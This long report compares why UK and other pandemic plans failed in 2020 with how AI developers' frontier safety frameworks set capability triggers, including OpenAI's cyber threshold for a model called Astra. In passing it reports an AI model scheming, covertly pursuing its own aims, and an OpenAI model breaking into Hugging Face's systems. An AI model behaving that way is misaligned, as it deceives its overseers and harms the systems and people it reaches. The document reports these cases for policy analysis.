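# Why Pandemic Plans Failed in 2020 and What AI Frameworks Built on Triggers Can Learn

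## Preparedness plans, triggers and AI safety frameworks

In a pandemic preparedness plan, a government sets out before any outbreak how it will respond to a disease that spreads worldwide. Many of the plans in place at the start of 2020 dealt mainly with influenza, which had caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. COVID-19 is caused by a coronavirus, and several of those plans suited it poorly.

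Companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models now publish documents of a similar form, called frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will assess and limit catastrophic risk from those models. The core of a framework is the developer's promise to put certain protections in place if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. Health planners and AI developers both plan for a danger that has not yet arrived, so both have to guess what it will look like.

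### What a pandemic plan contains

Pandemic planners cannot stockpile for every possible disease, so they assume one scenario, with a rate of spread, a share of people who fall ill and a share who die, and plan hospital capacity, drug supplies and staffing to match. The UK's 2011 influenza strategy, for example, uses a "reasonable worst case", a single scenario that is severe but plausible.

The plans then divide a pandemic into phases. The World Health Organization (WHO) used six in its 2009 influenza guidance, from viruses that circulate only among animals up to sustained outbreaks in more than one region of the world. In 2013 it replaced them with four broader ones. National plans attach responses to the phases, starting with laboratory testing and surveillance and moving on to antiviral drugs, vaccine orders and perhaps school closures. Non-pharmaceutical interventions are measures that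 slow spread without drugs or vaccines, from hand-washing advice to lockdown.

A trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, that sets off one of these responses. Insurance contracts are the clearest examples because the parties have to spell everything out. *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* (Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, 2025) describes a policy that covers Senegal against meningitis and against filoviruses, the family that includes Ebola. For filoviruses, the event covered is an outbreak in Senegal, the measure is the number of laboratory-confirmed cases, the threshold is the count at which the policy pays, and the response is the payment. Every trigger also needs a decider, a person or rule that determines whether the condition holds. In this policy the case count settles that, and no official has to agree.

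Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, uses a different trigger for its First Response Fund. The fund pays out when the WHO declares an emergency or a pandemic, so the decision depends on expert judgement. Madhav and colleagues list subjectivity and poor predictability as possible weaknesses of that design. The Senegal policy has a different weakness, which is that nobody knows the true number of cases early in an outbreak.

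Fixing such decisions beforehand saves time, which matters because an infection multiplies while officials deliberate, and early containment can stop an outbreak from reaching its full size. According to Madhav and colleagues, insurance with a numerical trigger pays within days or weeks, whereas insurance that reimburses proven losses typically takes months or years. The other reason is political. Closing schools or borders causes immediate, visible harm to prevent a harm that few people have yet seen, and ministers worry about elections, their reputations and the economy. Agreeing on a trigger in advance lets them have that argument at a calmer time.

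Madhav and colleagues do not want triggers for everything. When data are sparse, a yes-or-no condition, such as whether a new virus spreads steadily between people, may work better than a number. Leaving room for judgement lets experts respond to a threat that nobody described in advance, but it also allows political fears to influence decisions again.

A trigger can fail through a false alarm, when its condition is met without the danger behind it, or a missed event, when the danger arrives but the condition is not met. Even a correct trigger is of little use if it leaves too little lead time for the response to take effect after the threshold is crossed.

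### COVID-19 from December 2019 to April 2020

The main dates are these:

- 31 December 2019: health officials in Wuhan, China, report a cluster of pneumonia cases with no known cause.
- 11 January 2020: Chinese researchers publish the genome of a new coronavirus.
- 13 January: Thailand confirms the first case outside China.
- 20 January: Chinese authorities confirm that the virus passes from person to person.
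- 23 January: Wuhan goes into lockdown. The WHO's emergency committee, which is split, does not yet recommend declaring an emergency.
- 30 January: the WHO declares a public health emergency of international concern.
- 21 February: Italy finds a cluster of cases in Lombardy.
- 9 March: Italy announces a national lockdown.
- 11 March: the WHO's director-general calls the outbreak a pandemic.
- 23 March: the UK announces a lockdown.
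- 4 April: the WHO reports more than a million confirmed cases worldwide.

People often confuse the WHO's declaration of 30 January 2020 with its description of the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March. The January declaration was the highest formal alarm available at the time under the International Health Regulations, the treaty on outbreaks that cross borders. The treaty gives the director-general the power to make this declaration on the advice of an expert committee. Calling the outbreak a "pandemic" had no legal effect under the treaty.

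The WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern on 30 January 2020, when it knew of fewer than a hundred cases outside China. It described the outbreak as a pandemic 41 days later, on 11 March, when it counted more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries. Whether the alarm came late therefore depends heavily on which of these counts as the alarm. Italy and the UK imposed their national lockdowns in March, more than five weeks after the emergency declaration, which is the formal warning under the International Health Regulations.

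The January declaration itself depended on judgement. Madhav and colleagues cite an analysis of emergency committee deliberations over the years, which found that the committees had not applied the criteria for such declarations consistently.

### If-then commitments

The idea of deciding on responses in advance took shape in AI in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop it, explains it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. He gives the general form as "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place". If the mitigations are not ready, the developer delays release or further development until they are.

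Karnofsky works through in detail the case of a model that could advise a malicious person so well that the person had a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He calls this ability the "tripwire"; the term in most frameworks is now "capability threshold". A developer whose model reaches it may release the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release the model, or even keep it.

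Part of the appeal was that someone who expects this ability next year and someone who never expects it can sign the same promise, since it requires little beyond testing until a model is close to having it. The promise also helps a company's security and safety teams know what they have to finish, and roughly by when.

It is hard to tell when the "if" has been met. Developers cannot settle the matter by giving novices a model and seeing whether they can build and release a weapon, so they rely mostly on easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these tests is unlikely to be much help with a weapon, but one that does well may not be either. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, with safeguards required once tests suggest that the ability is near, before anyone has shown that it is present.

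A second gap is between a model's capability and the harm it causes. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, points out that frameworks use capability as a proxy for risk. Developers presume that a model above a certain capability level is too dangerous without protections. The actual harm depends on who uses the model and for what.

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024. Looking back, Anthropic (2026) described the problem as risks that do not exist when the policy is written but could emerge rapidly, and a health ministry could describe the next virus in similar terms.

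The parallel is limited because an AI developer creates the risk it plans for, unlike a health ministry preparing for a virus. The developer builds the model, chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests and usually judges the results. It can also halt the event it is planning for, which no government could do in January 2020, but it has commercial reasons not to.

### From a test result to a safeguard

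OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

In early August 2026, OpenAI's internal tests of Astra, a then-unreleased model, showed large gains in coding and cybersecurity. Staff weighed the results with expert assessments and concluded on 6 August that they could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI made this public the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that the company was also pausing work and slowing the model down.

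OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes work to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. After further evaluations, the company announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had rated at this level, and the rating required the company to add stronger safeguards.

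The response thus began almost four weeks before the finding was firm. That is Karnofsky's buffer at work, and it bought lead time.

| Part of the trigger | Senegal's outbreak insurance | OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Event covered | An outbreak of Ebola or a related virus | A model capable of severe cyberattacks |
| Measure | Laboratory-confirmed cases | Internal tests and expert assessments |
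| Threshold | A number of cases | A described ability to find and exploit unknown flaws |
| Response | A payment | Safeguards during development and before release |
| Decider | None beyond the count | OpenAI |

An outsider with the case figures could check whether the Senegal policy should pay out. Nobody outside OpenAI could have made the Astra finding in the same way, because the threshold is a description and the company held the evidence.

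### Who has a framework, and which laws require one

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish AI safety frameworks, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that have published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories without a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

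These documents change often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July as the fifth version of the year, and METR's *Published company policies* still listed it as Anthropic's newest in mid-November. The policy's thresholds cover help with known and with novel chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Since a rewrite in February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

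OpenAI's current framework, the second version, dates from April 2025 and tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it, though the Astra rating two weeks later was still based on the existing version. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also issued fuller versions of their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached.

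AI safety frameworks began as a voluntary practice and are now partly a legal duty. California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in 2025. New York has the RAISE Act, and Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, as WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported. All three laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute study *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In the EU, companies that sign the code of practice under the AI Act commit to a safety and security framework.

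*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's law relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. A company can therefore comply with the law while choosing most of its own thresholds.

Some developers now keep two documents, and a promise in one may not appear in the other, so anyone who judges a developer by only one could be misled. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the baseline requirements of the Californian and European rules, and keeps it alongside its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

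The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, finds that leading AI companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks and found a median of about 18%. A company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%. The scores depend on the assessors' criteria, but they reflect the complaint that many commitments are too vague for a reader to predict what the company will do or tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

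### The risk of a misfit

Clearer wording would not fix every problem, because an influenza plan can be precise about influenza and still be of little help against another disease. An AI framework built on a list of capabilities may run the same risk.

There is some evidence that it does. When OpenAI wrote its first framework in December 2023, its best public model was GPT-4. Pistillo notes that OpenAI's later model o1 showed dangerous capabilities the framework did not cover, such as scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. (Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which ran some of the tests of o1.) In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cybersecurity was on OpenAI's list of risks, but the company had not yet released the model responsible.

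Astra, by contrast, shows that a list can work when the danger resembles an entry on it. OpenAI had described the Critical cyber threshold about sixteen months before Astra met it, and the description was good enough for the company to recognise the danger and slow down. How far the comparison with 2020 holds depends on whether the influenza plans failed because they named the wrong disease or because of some other fault that a better list would not have fixed.

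## Finding out why the 2020 plans failed

Ministers, scientists and academics disagree about why the pandemic plans failed, and each explanation implies a different lesson for anyone drafting an AI framework. If the planners' mistake was preparing for the wrong disease, a developer should cover more dangers. If it was preparing to cope with a disaster they could have prevented, the developer should look closely at what actions its thresholds trigger. If written plans hardly mattered, the developer should put less effort into drafting and more into testing, security and spare capacity. The UK offers some of the best evidence because the people responsible for its plan have testified under oath to a public inquiry.

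### What the UK had planned

Before 2020 the UK had only one pandemic strategy, the Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* (2011). Officials wrote it after the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which proved mild, and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland adopted it. It had no review date and was still in force when COVID-19 arrived. According to the UK government's *Responding to a UK flu pandemic*, a new strategy replaced it only in March 2026.

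The planners took their numbers from twentieth-century influenza. In their reasonable worst case, up to 50% of the population would develop symptoms, in one or more waves of 15 weeks, and up to 2.5% of those people would die. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, applied these rates to the 67 million people living in the UK in 2020. Half of them is 33.5 million, and 2.5% of that is 837,500 deaths. (Baroness Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the UK's COVID-19 inquiry.)

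The department thought a disease was unlikely to be both so widespread and so severe, so it asked local planners to prepare for fewer deaths, between 210,000 and 315,000. Perhaps half of those deaths would occur within three weeks. The department also cautioned that the figures were not a forecast and did not account for the possible effects of drugs, hospital care and hygiene. In 2009, many people had mistaken the "reasonable" worst case for the likely one.

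The numbers rested on the premise that nobody could stop the virus. The department expected cases to appear around the world before anyone could act, because influenza has a short incubation period and people fly so much. It wrote that trying to halt the spread would be "a waste of public health resources and capacity". It also gave reasons for rejecting particular measures. Models suggested that cutting air travel to the UK by 90% would delay the peak by only one or two weeks, and cutting it by 99.9% by perhaps two months. The department found very little evidence that banning large gatherings slowed influenza, and thought that crowds might be good for morale. School closures could work, but only if they were long and children did not meet elsewhere.

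The strategy did contain triggers. In 2009 the UK had used the WHO's pandemic phases as triggers, which caused confusion because the country was well into its first wave by the time the WHO declared a pandemic. The department therefore set its own indicators. The first patient in the UK would start a phase of finding infected people, asking them to isolate and giving antiviral drugs to their contacts. Once the virus was spreading steadily among people with no link to a known case, the health service would turn to treating the sick with drugs from a national stockpile while it waited for a vaccine.

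The department thought the same plans could also be used for an outbreak of another disease, such as SARS in hospitals. The phrase for this was "ready for flu, ready for anything".

### The gap between two worst cases

Officials also ranked the risks facing the country in a classified assessment, which they revised every few years. The 2019 edition had two main scenarios for infectious diseases. It assumed that pandemic influenza would make 32.8 million people ill and kill 820,000, while any other emerging disease would make 2,000 ill and kill 200. COVID-19, which belonged to the second category, went on to kill more than 200,000 people in the UK, over a thousand times the number assumed.

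The smaller scenario was based on the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003. SARS is a more lethal relative of COVID-19 that infected about 8,000 people worldwide before health workers stopped it, with one confirmed case in the UK. The expert committee that advised on the scenario had called an outbreak of this kind probable, but said it could not estimate anything beyond that. The health department still based the scenario on SARS alone. Hallett considers this a significant error because the rest of government then assumed that only influenza could reach pandemic scale.

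The two figures are also less comparable than they look. The figure of 820,000 deaths was based on no countermeasures, while the figure of 200 was based on the assumption that basic contact tracing would end the outbreak. Planners thus had a scenario for a disease that nobody could stop and another for a disease that a small team could stop easily, but none for a disease that the country could stop only with great effort and sacrifice.

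The UK's planners had not underestimated severity. Matt Hancock, health secretary from July 2018 to June 2021, recalls in *First Witness Statement of Matt Hancock* (2023) that worst-case modelling in early 2020 pointed to over 500,000 deaths from COVID-19, well below the UK's worst-case figure for influenza.

### How COVID-19 differed from influenza

To contain an outbreak without drugs or vaccines, health workers find and isolate each sick person, then reach the people that person has infected before they infect others. Whether this can work depends on how much of the spread happens before symptoms, because people who feel well do not isolate. It also depends on the serial interval, the time between one person's first symptoms and those of the person they infect, because a shorter interval gives tracers less time.

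*Factors That Make an Infectious Disease Outbreak Controllable* (Fraser et al., 2004) estimated that at most about 11% of SARS transmission happened before symptoms, against 30–50% for influenza. It concluded that isolation and tracing could control SARS but would struggle to control influenza. *Temporal Dynamics in Viral Shedding and Transmissibility of COVID-19* (He et al., 2020) studied 77 pairs of COVID-19 patients in which one had infected the other. It estimated that 44% of transmission happened before symptoms and that the average serial interval, the time between the start of symptoms in the first patient and in the second, was 5.8 days.

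| | Pandemic influenza | SARS | COVID-19 in early 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection to first symptoms | 2–3 days | 4–5 days | about 5 days |
| Serial interval | about 3 days | about 8 days | 5–6 days |
| Spread before symptoms | 30–50% | up to 11% | about 44% |
| People infected by each case, without controls | 1.5–2 | about 3 | 2–3 |
| Drugs ready at the start | Stockpiled antivirals | None | None |
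| Wait for a vaccine | 4–6 months expected | None developed in time | About 11 months |

Suppose Anna infects Ben the day before her symptoms start. If they have influenza, Ben will fall ill about two days later and may be infectious a day before that. He can therefore already be passing the virus on when Anna first feels unwell, which leaves tracers no time. With COVID-19, Ben's symptoms take about five days to appear and he becomes infectious perhaps two days earlier. Tracers then have about two days from Anna's first symptoms to test her, question her and get Ben to stay at home. With SARS, Anna would probably not have infected Ben until she had been ill for several days, and Ben would have infected few people before he fell ill.

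Isolating people once they had symptoms was therefore not enough to stop COVID-19. If each patient infects 2.5 others and 44% of those infections happen before symptoms, then perfectly isolating every patient when symptoms start still leaves 2.5 × 0.44 = 1.1 new infections per case, and the epidemic keeps growing. For SARS, the same measure leaves about 3 × 0.11 = 0.33, and the outbreak dies out. Controlling COVID-19 also required tracers to find infected people who still felt healthy. Hellewell and colleagues (2020) simulated this in *Feasibility of Controlling COVID-19 Outbreaks by Isolation of Cases and Contacts* and found that when each case infected 2.5 people, tracers had to reach more than 70% of contacts to control most outbreaks.

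Influenza planners had judged contact tracing hopeless beyond the first few cases, and for influenza they had good reason. Against COVID-19, tracing had a limited chance of working in a country with fast tests and thousands of tracers, but the UK had neither.

The lack of drugs also affected tracing. Under the 2011 strategy, tracers could give a patient's close contacts antivirals to protect them. In 2020 they could only ask contacts to stay at home for up to two weeks, which is much harder to do, particularly for people who lose pay. Doctors also had few treatments to offer in the mass treatment phase. No drug had been clearly shown to reduce COVID-19 deaths until June 2020, when a British trial found that the steroid dexamethasone did so in severely ill patients. The UK began vaccinating people outside trials in December.

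But on the question of spread without symptoms, a government that kept its influenza assumptions would have done better than one that reasoned from SARS. Hancock describes a scientific consensus that coronaviruses do not spread without symptoms, which remained official UK advice until after American health officials changed theirs on 3 April 2020. When he raised reports of such spread, advisers told him that the reports were unproven or "translation errors". The influenza planners had accepted in 2011 that people with few or no symptoms might pass influenza on.

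### Wrong disease or wrong doctrine

Hallett concludes that "the UK prepared for the wrong pandemic". She argues that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable. SARS had spread between countries in 2003, and MERS, another deadly coronavirus, had appeared in 2012. The WHO put both on its list of research priorities in 2017 and added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown infection, in 2018. The UK had a separate programme for rare, dangerous infections, with testing, tracing and isolation as routine measures, but its four new centres for airborne diseases had eight beds between them. Hallett argues that if planners had joined this programme with pandemic planning, they would have designed those measures to scale up.

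The inquiry also asked for the national contingency plan for SARS that the government's risk assessments had repeatedly referred to from 2008 to 2019. It received only interim plans belonging to two public health agencies, and Hallett is not satisfied that a national plan ever existed.

In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 1 Public Hearing on 22 June 2023* (2023), Professor Sir Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, defends the attention to influenza. He argues that it was the largest predictable risk because anyone born after 1950 had typically lived through three influenza pandemics. He also says that experts were not thinking only about influenza, even though the documents were all about it. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning unit, gave the inquiry a more practical reason for the focus, saying that her staff did not have the capacity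 to plan for many scenarios.

Hancock agrees that the UK planned for the wrong disease but considers this the smaller error. He mainly blames the doctrine behind the plans, which was to contain the first few cases and, once that small capacity ran out, give up on controlling the disease and prepare for the consequences. Officials planned how to handle hundreds of thousands of bodies when they should have been trying to prevent those deaths. They never seriously considered suppression, which means reducing infections until the epidemic shrinks. They gave little more thought to mitigation, which slows an epidemic to lower its peak.

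Hancock has a stake in this account, since he was responsible for the strategy for eighteen months before the pandemic, and Hallett names him among those who failed to have its flaws examined. But others had made the same point earlier. Sir Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister in 2013 that officials used the risk assessment fairly well to cope with emergencies but only patchily to prevent them. He repeated the criticism twice in 2014 and told the inquiry that he had begun to sound "like a broken record". Whitty "half" agrees with Hancock. He accepts that the UK gave too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but he thinks a government also needs a plan for when everything else fails, including where to bury people.

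If Hancock is right, the 2011 strategy would have served the UK badly even against influenza, and evidence from 2020 gives this some support. *Decreased Influenza Activity During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Olsen et al., 2020) covered Australia, Chile and South Africa from April to July, their usual influenza season. Laboratories tested more than 83,000 samples and found the virus in only 51, because measures against COVID-19 had almost eliminated it. The same measures would probably work less well against a pandemic strain, since most people have some immunity to seasonal influenza but would have little to a new strain. Still, the results show that the British planners' premise that nobody could stop influenza was much too strong.

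Adding a coronavirus to the list would not have corrected that premise. The SARS scenario suggests that a coronavirus plan might have assumed about 2,000 cases, no spread before symptoms, and contact tracing that quickly succeeded.

### Plans without capacity, and warnings without action

Several of the officials who maintained the plans came to doubt the value of planning documents in general. "We were overreliant on plans, period," Sir Christopher Wormald, the senior civil servant at the health department, told the inquiry. Whitty looked at the 2011 strategy when the pandemic began and found little he could use in it. He also doubts that the update that officials proposed in 2018 would have helped, because in government a "refresh" leaves the underlying approach unchanged.

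He argues that no two pandemics are the same. Lockdown would have been excessive against swine flu in 2009 and useless against HIV, plague or cholera, though it might have worked in 1918. A government that prepares a response for each scenario will usually have prepared for the wrong one. It does better to maintain general capabilities that it can expand quickly, such as laboratories, contact tracers and people with the authority to use them. He adds that ministers have to pay for this as they would for insurance, and that a new plan without new money seldom works.

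Testing fits this explanation well. Public Health England, the agency then in charge, had a working test within three days of the virus's genome being published. But when Hancock visited its laboratory in north London, he found two scientists transferring samples by hand. The contact tracers had a similar problem, because they were used to small outbreaks of illnesses such as Legionnaires' disease. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser in 2020, thought the UK was far less able than Germany to scale up its diagnostics industry.

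Some successes also came from capacity that nobody had built for a pandemic. British laboratories had invested in genome sequencing for other purposes, and at one point they supplied more than half of the virus sequences in the WHO's collection. Civil servants who had studied the supply of medicines before Brexit applied that knowledge to keeping hospitals stocked.

General capabilities do not explain everything, however, because which ones a government funds, and how large it makes them, depends on what it expects to do with them. The UK kept a large stockpile of antivirals because its doctrine was to treat people, and it did not build mass testing because nobody intended to use it. The head of Public Health England told the inquiry that his agency had never planned for mass testing and that it regarded a few hundred cases of a dangerous disease as "large scale".

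The government had plenty of warning about these weaknesses. In 2003 and 2004, rehearsals of a SARS outbreak found weaknesses in contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment and spare hospital capacity. In 2005 a public health agency reported that tracing and quarantine had controlled SARS abroad without a rapid test, a drug or a vaccine, and that the UK would need many more staff to do the same.

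Exercise Alice, in February 2016, came closest to the events of 2020. Officials simulated an outbreak of MERS that began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with up to 650 contacts. The participants asked for 12 actions, including a test with a plan to scale it up, a briefing on how South Korea had handled MERS the year before, and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. Nobody assigned them to anyone. The health department partly completed some of the actions, but it never produced the briefing on South Korea or planned for quarantine. The body that represents local councils did not learn of the exercise until 2022.

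Exercise Cygnus followed in October 2016. More than 950 people spent three days working through a simulated influenza pandemic that had infected up to half the population and caused between 200,000 and 400,000 excess deaths. They concluded that the UK's plans and capabilities were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Ministers discussed the exercise in February 2017 and agreed to consider keeping non-essential workers at home and more radical ways to slow transmission. The board they set up for this work left both out of its programme. It did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and work on updating the strategy stopped in March 2019, when the government moved staff to preparations for leaving the EU.

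Alice largely supports the view that the UK had the answers and failed to act on them. Cygnus is weaker evidence because the exercise began in the seventh week of the simulated pandemic, when participants could no longer try to stop it. Most of its lessons concerned hospitals, social care and excess deaths, so a government that followed all of them would have been better at coping with a catastrophe. Emergency legislation drafted after Cygnus did help, because it was easy to adapt in 2020. No UK exercise tested mass testing, mass tracing or lockdown. Planners rehearsed what they already expected to do, so the exercises could not easily expose the premise behind the strategy.

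### The case that the plans were sound

Critics of lockdown take the opposite view, that the plans were sensible and governments were wrong to drop them. Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, political scientists at Princeton, make this case in *In Covid's Wake* (2025). They point out that planners before 2020 had studied non-pharmaceutical interventions, found the evidence for many of them weak and warned of the harm they could do. The WHO's 2019 influenza guidance, for example, advised against contact tracing, quarantine of exposed people, border closures and screening of travellers in any pandemic. Then China locked down Wuhan, a WHO mission praised the result, and governments elsewhere followed within weeks. Macedo and Lee argue that leaders stopped weighing harms against benefits and treated people who asked about them as irresponsible. They also find that American states with stricter measures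 did not have clearly lower death rates before vaccines arrived.

Some of Hallett's criticisms are hard to dispute. The British government had never assessed the risks of a lockdown before it imposed one. In 2022 an official board noted that lockdown had contributed to a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020, and called the omission a significant gap. Hallett quotes the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse, who described lockdown as an improvised measure with "no clear expectations as to what it would achieve". She also criticises the 2011 strategy for failing to match possible responses to the severity of a disease. Its table of mild, moderate and severe pandemics describes what to expect in each case but rarely what to do.

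The plan may still have been a bad one, even though the government abandoned it in haste. The old advice was based on evidence about influenza, which has a short serial interval and for which drugs had been stockpiled. Following the strategy exactly in March 2020 would have meant moving to mass treatment when no treatment was available. The department had also left itself more room to impose restrictions than its critics or defenders suggest, since it described the rule against them as a working presumption and reserved legal compulsion as a last resort.

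Sweden is the best example for Macedo and Lee's argument. It relied mostly on voluntary measures and kept schools for younger children open. Over the whole pandemic it had fewer excess deaths than most of Europe, although it did much worse than Norway and Finland in 2020. The commission that reviewed its response in 2022 called the voluntary approach broadly right but found that the government should have taken stronger measures in February and March 2020. Sweden's record therefore counts against the idea that long, compulsory lockdowns were the only workable response, but it gives less support to waiting to act.

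### Taiwan, South Korea and New Zealand

The official counts below miss some deaths, particularly in the UK's first wave, but the differences between countries are far too large to be explained by undercounting. The last column gives each country's place in the 2019 Global Health Security Index, a ranking of 195 countries by their readiness for epidemics.

| Country | Recorded COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020 | Deaths per million people | Place in 2019 index |
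|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 7 | 0.3 | Not ranked |
| New Zealand | 25 | 5 | 35th |
| South Korea | about 900 | 18 | 9th |
| Canada | about 15,600 | 410 | 5th |
| United Kingdom | about 73,000 | 1,100 | 2nd |

Taiwan had suffered badly from SARS in 2003. It began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, restricted travel early, and could identify and quarantine possibly exposed people within a few days. South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during its MERS outbreak in 2015, and afterwards added isolation beds and built up a network of public and private laboratories. Its regulators approved a commercial test for COVID-19 on 4 February 2020.

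Whitty disputes that these countries support the "wrong disease" explanation, although both had prepared after a coronavirus. Most of South Korea's MERS patients were infected in hospitals, so the country learned little from the outbreak about stopping a virus from spreading in the community. He says its officials concluded that they had underinvested in public health generally, and he cites Canada as having drawn a similar lesson from SARS. Canada's results in 2020 were much better than the UK's but much worse than South Korea's, so experience and reinvestment do not seem sufficient.

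Another difference, according to Hallett, is that health officials in East Asia believed they could halt a virus with the right infrastructure. Taiwan and South Korea had relevant experience, larger capacity and a doctrine of stopping the disease, so we cannot tell from their success alone which mattered most.

New Zealand's experience helps to separate the possible causes of failure. The country had no recent coronavirus outbreak of its own, started from an influenza plan, and ranked well below the UK for preparedness. *Successful Elimination of Covid-19 Transmission in New Zealand* (Baker, Wilson and Anglemyer, 2020) describes how the government began implementing the influenza plan in February. By mid-March it was clear that the virus was spreading in the community and that the country could not test and trace fast enough to contain it. The government then switched from mitigation to elimination.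 It closed the border to almost all foreigners on 19 March and locked the country down on 26 March, before anyone there had died of the disease. By early June the country had no known active cases.

So a country could plan for the wrong disease, start with too few contact tracers, and still do very well if it changed its aim in time. This favours Hancock's explanation over Hallett's headline and counts against the claim that abandoning the plan was the mistake. But the influenza plan New Zealand abandoned differed from the UK's. It included stages called "keep it out" and "stamp it out", so the officials who had to act were already familiar with border controls and the idea of stopping an outbreak.

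New Zealand also had advantages that no plan could give the UK. It is remote, its first case came at the end of February, and its leaders had watched northern Italy's hospitals fill before they decided. *Establishment and Lineage Dynamics of the SARS-CoV-2 Epidemic in the UK* (du Plessis et al., 2021) traced the UK's first wave to more than a thousand separate introductions of the virus. The same decision in London in mid-March would have come later in the epidemic and cost more. South Korea, with a busy capital and thousands of cases by early March, controlled its first wave without a national lockdown because of its laboratories and contact tracers. A country with little testing and tracing capacity could still succeed by acting drastically while it had few cases, but one with plenty had less drastic options.

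### Whether preparedness scores predicted deaths

The Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and the UK second in 2019, and British officials took comfort from such ratings. Hallett replies that nobody had asked what the UK was prepared for. It was prepared to carry out the 2011 strategy.

Early studies seemed to show that the index was worthless. Abbey and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index Is Not Predictive of Coronavirus Pandemic Responses Among Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development Countries*, found that it did not predict how well those richer countries had done. Some analysts even found more recorded deaths in countries with higher scores. If correct, this would be strong evidence for Wormald's and Whitty's doubts about plans, because the index draws heavily on published laws and documents. (The assessors who score AI frameworks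 also work from published documents.)

Recorded deaths are a poor measure of whether preparation worked. A country with good laboratories finds and counts more of its COVID-19 deaths, so better preparation can make its record look worse. Rich countries also have high preparedness scores and many old people, who were by far the most likely to die. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) corrected for both problems in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a Predictor of COVID-19 Excess Mortality Standardised for Under-Reporting and Age Structure* by using excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, and adjusting for age. After these corrections, countries with higher scores had lower mortality on average. This result undermines the claim that preparation made no difference, but it is not conclusive because the excess deaths for many poorer countries are model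 estimates.

The United States remained an exception in this re-analysis, with far more deaths than its score would suggest. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) may have found part of the reason. In *Pandemic Preparedness and COVID-19*, they compared 177 countries up to September 2021 and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection rates. Infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and one another, but the scores hardly measured trust.

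## Choosing which dangers the framework covers

Writing a framework starts with deciding which dangers it will cover. British pandemic planners listed new infectious diseases as well as influenza, but they wrongly assumed that an outbreak of a new disease would stay as small as SARS. An AI developer can make the same kind of mistake by naming the right danger but misjudging how or at what stage it will arise.

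### What three developers list

The frameworks cover only very large harms. OpenAI's minimum is thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. One of its thresholds concerns new weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19.

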